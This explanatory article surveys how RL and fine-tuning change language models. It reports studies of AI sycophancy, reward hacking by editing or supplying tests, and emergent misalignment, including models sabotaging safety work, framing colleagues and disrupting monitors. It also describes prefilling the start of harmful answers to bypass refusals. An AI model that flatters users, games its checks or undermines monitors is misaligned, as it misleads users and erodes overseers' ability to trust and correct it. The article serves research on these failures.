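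The researchers then repeated two of their training runs, one with DPO and one with a method for reasoning called PRIME, and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched the models from the first runs on 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights, respectively, and scored slightly higher on tests. The changed weights were in nearly every layer. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

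Rounding is much of the reason that reinforcement learning appears to change only a small part of the network. Most developers store weights in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a weight has to change by about 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction. Supervised fine-tuning usually takes larger steps because it remains stable at higher learning rates.

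A direct test supports this explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning in a more precise number format. The model performed just as well, but training no longer left weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticised how Mukherjee and colleagues had counted unchanged weights. They had treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, but the smallest difference that bfloat16 can store depends on the size of the weight. In a count that allowed for this, 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning scored by automatic checks, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

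The contrast between the two methods is real, but it mostly reflects many tiny changes that the number format rounds away. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments suggest that the changes are tiny because a model needs only a small adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers with ordinary supervised training, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made hardly any difference, with 69.8% unchanged when they used one and 68.8% when they didn't.

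The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how precisely training changed the behaviour. Thinking Machines' experiments show that a tiny correction can hold everything a model learns from a reward, and such a correction can also spread a bad habit to every conversation. Different runs can also change the weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two models after reinforcement learning and found that their updates to the same layer were nearly orthogonal, so knowing the direction of one would not help to predict the other's.

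### Forgetting and closeness to the reference model

Shenfeld and colleagues measured side effects in behaviour instead. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success, on the same prompts and without a KL penalty. They then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered skills such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Because training settings affect the trade-off between learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results of each method.

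Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old ones nearly intact. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing some of the old abilities. The loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop on other tasks. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

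The proposed explanation starts from the fact that reinforcement learning trains on answers the policy itself writes. Suppose the reference model has two correct ways to answer a question, which it uses 30% and 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 75% and 25%. This has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the reference model, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Supervised fine-tuning copies whatever examples it gets, so if they all show the rarer way, the divergence rises to 2.30.

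Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting point. Real training may not quite reach that policy. If each answer has its own adjustable raw score, plain gradient steps raise the score of the more common correct answer faster, because the policy writes it more often. The split between the correct answers is then more lopsided than 75 to 25, which would fit the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured.

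One experiment tested what causes forgetting by training a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones. The classifier could answer with any digit of the right parity, so many solutions were equally correct. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

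Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on bad answers, making them less likely. An experiment on the chemistry task showed that this wasn't why it caused less forgetting. A method that sampled from the policy and trained only on the correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while one that learned from bad answers written by another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. With the right examples, supervised fine-tuning can do better than reinforcement learning. For the digit task, the team worked out which labels required the least change to the classifier, and training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

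These results are good evidence about side effects on unrelated abilities, at least in models of this size. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

These findings apply only partly to training on human preferences. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing the policy once every answer is right, but a reward model can nearly always score some other answer slightly higher, so the policy may keep moving away from the reference model. Preference training can also weaken skills the model already had, as InstructGPT's "alignment tax" showed. Closeness to the reference model is averaged over everything the policy might write, so a policy can stay close overall and still become far more sycophantic.

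### Safety training and the first few tokens

A policy that changes as little as possible may learn a behaviour only where its score depends on it. Refusals are the best-known case. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model, whose safety training combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. They compared its token probabilities with the pretrained model's on answers to harmful requests, and found that the two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

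Even without safety training, the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses. The pretrained model gave harmful answers to about 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I cannot fulfill", this fell to about 5%, because text that starts this way usually continues as a refusal. During safety training, the model could therefore get nearly all of the reward by becoming more likely to produce such openings.

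The chat model refused almost every harmful request when asked normally. But when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce one about 42% of the time, and with ten tokens it did so more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, a model that has already learned to refuse rarely starts a harmful answer, so it gets little training in stopping partway through one.

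Qi and colleagues mostly repaired this with supervised fine-tuning. They wrote examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. After training on these, the model completed fewer than 5% of the harmful answers they had begun for it.

Newer models had the same weakness in milder or more complicated forms. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Jiawei Zhang and colleagues, tested open models from several developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, and found that their refusals often failed once a harmful answer had begun. Partway through the answer, the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The models then refused nearly every time, even after thousands of tokens of harmful text and with no change to their weights. They could evidently still detect the harm, but training had tied the refusal to the start of a turn, so it did not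 produce the intended behaviour in all the intended situations.

### Sixty runs with self-chosen rewards

Chance affects the outcome more when the reward leaves most of it undetermined. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested an extreme case by letting Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, choose its own rewards. The model answered 2,400 prompts 16 times each, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it had to name a reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and GRPO used that number as the answer's score. The reply containing the number was rewarded only for being valid, so training did not directly favour high ratings.

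Zhong ran this 60 times, starting from the same model and using the same prompts in the same order. In 30 runs, Zhong told the model in the follow-up question that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other 30, Zhong only asked for a reward. Within each set of 30, only the random seed differed.

The runs produced very different personas, meaning coherent characters that a model takes on across many situations. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings or being conscious. After training, one model called itself Llama-3 and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Some spoke of bliss or of loving the universe, one became a party loyalist, and one wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Another learned to declare its own answers complete and worth full marks, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

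Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most design choices separately. Many of the trained models also answered "Yes" to almost any question, so a claim to be conscious may mean very little. Zhong therefore also reported results without the models that did this excessively.

Chance has an unusually large effect when the model that scores the answers changes along with the model being trained. If a few early answers happen to be pious and score well, the next version of the scoring model may rate piety even higher. RLHF normally prevents this feedback loop by keeping the reward model fixed during a run. Different runs then shift the trained model in the same direction on the traits that the scores cover, while chance has more influence on its other traits.

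Even an open-ended reward can produce consistent results. *What am I, if not an AI?* used reinforcement learning to stop two chat models from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying what they should be instead. Most runs with Mistral 7B converged on the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range, mostly rural and working-class Americans. The reward didn't specify any of these personas, so a developer who repeats a run and gets the same result can't conclude that the reward specified it, because it may have come from the starting model.

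## Two failures in ChatGPT traced to their reward signals

OpenAI has twice publicly explained how training gave ChatGPT an unintended habit. In 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update flattered people. In 2026 it traced ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins to a reward meant to encourage a playful personality. Outsiders have to rely heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish.

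### The search for the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The team was not especially alarmed, since a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

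The habit was much easier to see with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. A user on the forum Hacker News complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that the word "goblin" came up in almost every conversation. ChatGPT had written of exclusions hiding "like little goblins" and of things turning into "legal goblins". OpenAI investigated again and found that the creatures appeared especially often in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

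ChatGPT's personalities work through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt for the Nerdy personality included instructions to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

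OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality prompts because goblins were becoming more common from one model to the next. A playful prompt might well produce more goblins than a plain one without such training, but that alone would not explain the increase. With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for encouraging the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

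The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The Deep Feed (2026) wrongly reported that the signal scored creature words 76.2% more favourably, while Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quoted the figure correctly. The gap within each dataset could be tiny or very large. OpenAI also didn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with a positive gap in 16. If the words were unrelated to the score, at least 16 of 21 datasets would show a positive gap only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though OpenAI picked out this signal because it looked unusual.

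The audit also can't show that the words themselves raised the reward. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways. In that case, a reward that accurately measured playfulness would still have made goblins more common, as it would any trait that correlates with high scores. Replacing the goblin with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would test this more directly, but OpenAI reported no such test. It also didn't say whether people or an AI judge gave the scores, so it is unclear whether this was reinforcement learning on human preferences or on some other reward.

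### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But when it tracked the words during training, it found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. The behaviour therefore spread beyond the situation in which it was rewarded. The ideal solution to the training objective would have left answers to other prompts unchanged.

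Mentions of goblins can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be much rarer without it. Suppose goblins appear in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.025% of other answers. If training triples both rates, to 6% and 0.075%, most users without the Nerdy prompt will still rarely see one.

If training made the word more likely in general, we would expect its use to rise by the same proportion with and without the prompt. Adding 1.1 to the raw score that the network gives a rare word roughly triples its probability, whatever that probability was, so an update that added 1.1 in every context would roughly triple mentions of goblins in both cases.

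The network could instead have learned to use the word more often only under the Nerdy prompt, but the Nerdy reward scored only answers written with that prompt, so it never penalized goblins in other answers. A KL penalty would hardly have helped, because raising the share of answers with goblins from 0.025% to 0.075% takes a divergence of only about 0.0003.

The increases were less even in ordinary ChatGPT use. According to PC Gamer's reading of an OpenAI chart, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The habit seems to have spread most to the personalities most like Nerdy. But a rise of 3,881% multiplies the rate by about 40 and a rise of 64% by only 1.6, which is hard to reconcile with the "nearly the same relative proportion"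 reported for training. The training comparison may have covered a different period or mix of prompts, but OpenAI published too little to tell.

### A controlled test of the spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the same kind of spread with supervised fine-tuning on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin, then trained separate copies of each model on them under different system prompts. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, and the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher with it than with the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The Llama model then mentioned goblins in 60% of answers with that prompt and 51% with other prompts.

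Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a chat model plays when it has no special instructions. They suggest that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes the persona will change behaviour everywhere. To test this, they compared the model's internal representation of each prompt with its representation when there is no system prompt. The closer the two were before training, the further the trained habit tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

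Taken alone, the result for the Nerdy-style prompt counts against OpenAI's explanation, since the habit should have stayed confined to that prompt. But how far the habit spread depended heavily on earlier training. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under various persona prompts, and the models did so in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When they repeated this with a model that had already learned the habit with no system prompt, the persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46% to 68%. ChatGPT had been through many rounds of training by GPT-5.4, and its mentions of goblins had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1, so it may have been closer to the second case.

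Reinforcement learning can also spread a behaviour from one prompt to others. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems, using an automatic check with a loophole that let the model supply its own test. They trained it only with a prompt about being an expert programmer. After training, the model exploited the loophole in about 50% of its answers with that prompt and in 42% to 55% with three others, including one that told it not to.

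As a remedy, they added a KL penalty on the model's behaviour with no system prompt while training it under another prompt. In the coding experiment, this cut cheating to 0.2% or less under all four prompts and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but removed most of the improvement. In the supervised goblin experiment, the new penalty cut the Llama model's mentions under other prompts from 51% to 6% and preserved the habit under the training prompt. Developers might therefore be able to train a playful personality without changing the model's default behaviour, at least in small models.

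### Outputs reused as training data

Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, this was a second way that mentions of goblins spread. The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so goblins became more common in the model's output. Some of that output then went into the fine-tuning data, and the model learned to imitate it. If developers reuse a Nerdy answer without its system prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers.

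A loop like this can turn a modest effect into a large one. Suppose a word appears in 1% of answers and each round of reinforcement learning triples its odds. If every new model started afresh, each would end up at about 3%. But if each new model is first trained to imitate the last one's answers, and copies the rate exactly, the word's frequency rises to about 3%, 8% and then 21% over three rounds. Removing the reward after the third round would leave the frequency at 21%. The KL penalty would then help to keep it there, because the reference model would use the word just as often.

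OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is probably the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

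Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references.

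### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days but raised more serious concerns. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

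OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with OpenAI's model specification and liked by users. Teams test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

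OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Earlier the same week, OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

### How a third reward can reverse a ranking

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. The model could give a candid answer that points out the flaw or a flattering one that praises the plan. Training originally uses a main reward that favours the candid answer and a smaller one for a friendly tone. The developers then add user ratings as a third reward. The numbers here are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own.

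| Reward | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Friendly tone | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Weighted sum of two** | | **0.68** | **0.56** |
| User ratings | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted sum of three** | | **0.77** | **0.83** |

The main reward is unchanged and still gives the candid answer the higher score, but its share of the total weight has fallen from 70% to 54%, and the flattering answer now has the higher total. In this example, the order reverses once the weight on user ratings passes 0.2.

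If the model gives the flattering answer 30% of the time before reinforcement learning and $\beta = 10$, optimisation with two rewards cuts that share to 11%, but optimisation with three raises it to 44%.

Testing each change separately can miss a reversal like this. Suppose the developers give user ratings a weight of only 0.15, which cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.12 to 0.03. Another team improves the model's memory, which makes flattery more personal and raises its score for tone from 0.7 to 0.95. The candid answer still leads by 0.045 with the memory change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.045 when both changes are made.

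The share of flattering answers would rise from 11% to 24% with the ratings alone, to 21% with the memory alone and to 40% with both. Anyone who checked only which answer scored higher would approve each change and miss the increase in sycophancy.

### Tests that missed the sycophancy

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before the launch, although its model specification explicitly discouraged it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. They also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health, but a model can do well on those and still be sycophantic elsewhere, for example by praising a bad business plan.

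OpenAI also ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users. The company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI had already used the new reward signal to train the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a test that counted those ratings was unlikely to reveal their flaws.

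The best warning came from staff who know the model specification well and who spend time talking to each new model before launch, an exercise that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, though OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company weighed the testers' unease against good test results and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

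After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

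OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose from several default personalities. The choice of personalities, meant as a remedy for the flattery, later included Nerdy and so helped to produce the goblins.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, many users complained that it lacked the rapport they had had with GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the older model back for paying customers. Their complaints suggest that a developer can't treat everything users like about an agreeable model as a mistake, though these users were not necessarily asking for the flattery of the withdrawn update.

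### Outside evidence on ratings and memory

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Meta, examined several possible sources of sycophancy, including human preferences and personalisation. An AI grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the agreement was appropriate. Across 12,759 comparisons from the Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preference was weak, and some of it was for agreeing with users who were right.

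The preference for agreeable answers was much stronger where it was most harmful. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points in the Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. User ratings can therefore favour flattery, as OpenAI suspected, but the effect depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what they think they are judging. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT are probably more like Arena votes than paid annotation, though the Meta team had no ChatGPT data to check this.

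OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a description of the user placed directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points with no further training. Placing a conversation with a different user there also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The users were synthetic and their messages were written to invite agreement, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. Still, a developer who tests a reward without users' memories in the context may underestimate how sycophantic the finished product will be.

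### The two cases compared

Both models seem to have learned to produce what their rewards measured. The users who tried the new GPT-4o liked it, and GPT-5.4 was evidently playful under the Nerdy prompt, though OpenAI published no measure of how well it played the role. The Nerdy reward was closer to its designers' intention, because they wanted playfulness itself. User approval was only a rough guide to what the designers of GPT-4o wanted, since their own specification ruled out earning it by flattery.

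The goblins are mainly a failure to confine a behaviour to the context it suits. A user who has chosen a nerdy mentor may enjoy the occasional goblin, but a user with a question about an insurance policy probably won't. The GPT-4o update changed the default model for everyone, so its flattery did not spread from one prompt to others. Instead, the model failed to distinguish between situations within ordinary conversation, where encouragement may help someone nervous about a sensible decision but harm someone about to make a reckless one.

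The designers had reason to reward playfulness, which brought creature words as a side effect, and user satisfaction, which brought agreement. The word "goblin" in a contract summary is merely annoying, but OpenAI linked the flattery to mental health risks.

Neither case shows what disposition the training produced. GPT-5.5 may have mentioned goblins because training had made that word more likely, or because it had taught the model to play a generally whimsical character. OpenAI wrote that the updated GPT-4o "aimed to please the user", but a model that had only picked up a supportive writing style might have given many of the same answers. OpenAI reported no experiment on either model to distinguish these explanations.

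A company's own account also can't establish how much each cause contributed unless the company runs the experiments and publishes the results. The blogger andreeabogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, listed what was missing from the goblin investigation, including absolute rates, confidence intervals, and how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward, the reused data, and users who had started to imitate the model. The case against the Nerdy reward is strong but circumstantial. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without that reward, or without the reused answers, and measure how often the model mentioned goblins.

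The evidence about GPT-4o is weaker. Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it does not show whether the thumbs-up signal, the memory or the fresher data mattered most. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

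Published cases are also a biased sample, because companies can only explain failures that somebody notices. Users and staff spotted the flattery within days, and anyone can search for the word "goblin". A slight change in how readily a model recommends a lawyer or defends an unpopular opinion would be much harder to find. Even the mentions of goblins did not show up in OpenAI's usual evaluations or training metrics, and the team first counted them only because one researcher happened to notice a few.

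## How training on one kind of conduct changes conduct in general

ChatGPT's goblins were a harmless habit that spread from one system prompt to others, but worse conduct can spread much further. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained chat models to write code with deliberate security flaws. The models then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training a model to behave well in one area might likewise improve its conduct elsewhere.

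### Emergent misalignment

Betley's team used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o and other models to imitate insecure answers to 6,000 requests for help with Python. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect on general conduct was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the data framed as educational, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause.

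Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The team fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one field, then gave it 44 test prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. An AI grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

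Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Safety training offered no real protection, since a version of GPT-4o without it ended up about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

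Wang and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Another model graded its answers in four fields and rewarded wrong ones. Both misalignment and incoherence grew during training, so the team tested each model at the last point where less than 5% of its answers were incoherent. The team still found significant misalignment in many of the fields. This time, versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned than versions with it. The team suggests this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so the model's initial behaviour matters more.

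A reward conveys so little information that training on it could hardly have created a malicious character from nothing. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the pretrained model already represents it.

### The toxic persona

To look for such a representation, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test prompts rose most after training on wrong answers. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation, so they could add the features one at a time to the original model and see whether it started to misbehave. They kept the ten with the most control over misalignment.

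The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm and satire. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, the reasoning models mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning more often than before.

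Other researchers found a similar direction in an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adding this single direction to the normal chat model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and that removing it from the misaligned version eliminated the misalignment.

These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they change the behaviour directly. They also suggest a way to catch misalignment early. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero.

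Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it. The same number of training steps in a different field, good health advice, cut the misalignment score to 0.5%, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level.

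### The persona selection account

Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah offered a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, which Anthropic published in 2026. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. If further training changes the Assistant's traits, or makes a different character more prominent, the model's behaviour changes wherever that character appears.

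A simple calculation illustrates how this could work. Treat the model as a mixture of a conscientious character and a malicious one, with weights $w_{\text{good}}$ and $w_{\text{bad}}$. Each training example, a prompt $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, shifts weight towards the character more likely to have written that answer:

$$\frac{w'_{\text{bad}}}{w'_{\text{good}}}=\frac{w_{\text{bad}}}{w_{\text{good}}}\;\prod_i\frac{p_{\text{bad}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_{\text{good}}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

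Suppose the malicious character starts with a weight of 0.1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the malicious character inserts a security flaw half the time and the conscientious character does so 1% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so two examples raise its weight to about 71%. If the user has asked for flawed code to use in a security class, both characters would supply it, so the example hardly changes the weights. This matches the result with educational code.

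The calculation also predicts a threshold when the training data mixes secure and insecure answers. The conscientious character is twice as likely as the malicious one to give a secure answer, so each secure answer halves the odds of the malicious character. With these invented numbers, the malicious character gains only if more than about 15% of the examples are insecure. Wang and colleagues did find thresholds, but they were higher and differed between code and health advice.

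But the calculation greatly overestimates how much training the reversal takes. If evidence added up, it would take about 34,000 secure examples to cancel 6,000 insecure ones, but in practice about 120 were enough. Examples probably don't add up this way in gradient training. Once a model gives the trained answers, further examples barely change its weights, so it may never have favoured the malicious character by much. The persona account is useful for predicting the direction of a change, but this version can't predict how much training the change will take.

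### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Developers of commercial models do reward cheating by accident, though none would deliberately reward bad medical advice. Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of rewarding cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments, taken from Anthropic's production training, where such cheating worked. Automatic checks, rather than human preferences, determined the reward. At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

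Outsiders can't repeat this exactly because they don't have Anthropic's environments or Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, on competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Most of the reward came from passing the tests, which a model could also do by cheating in any of three ways.

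In one version of the experiment, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing these ways to cheat, then ran reinforcement learning without mentioning the cheats. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved. The average covers six tests, including two not shown that added almost nothing to it.

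| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Betley's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

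Most of the effect comes from one test, framing a colleague, which contributed nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the first run with Olmo 7B. The two runs with the smaller model also differed a great deal on this test, although only the random seed had changed. On general questions like those Betley's team used, the models misbehaved no more than 3.5% of the time.

To isolate the effect of cheating, Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same environments with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for the smaller one was less clear because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. The documents about cheating made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid's team had reported no such increase. Some of the harm may therefore come from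 training on these documents.

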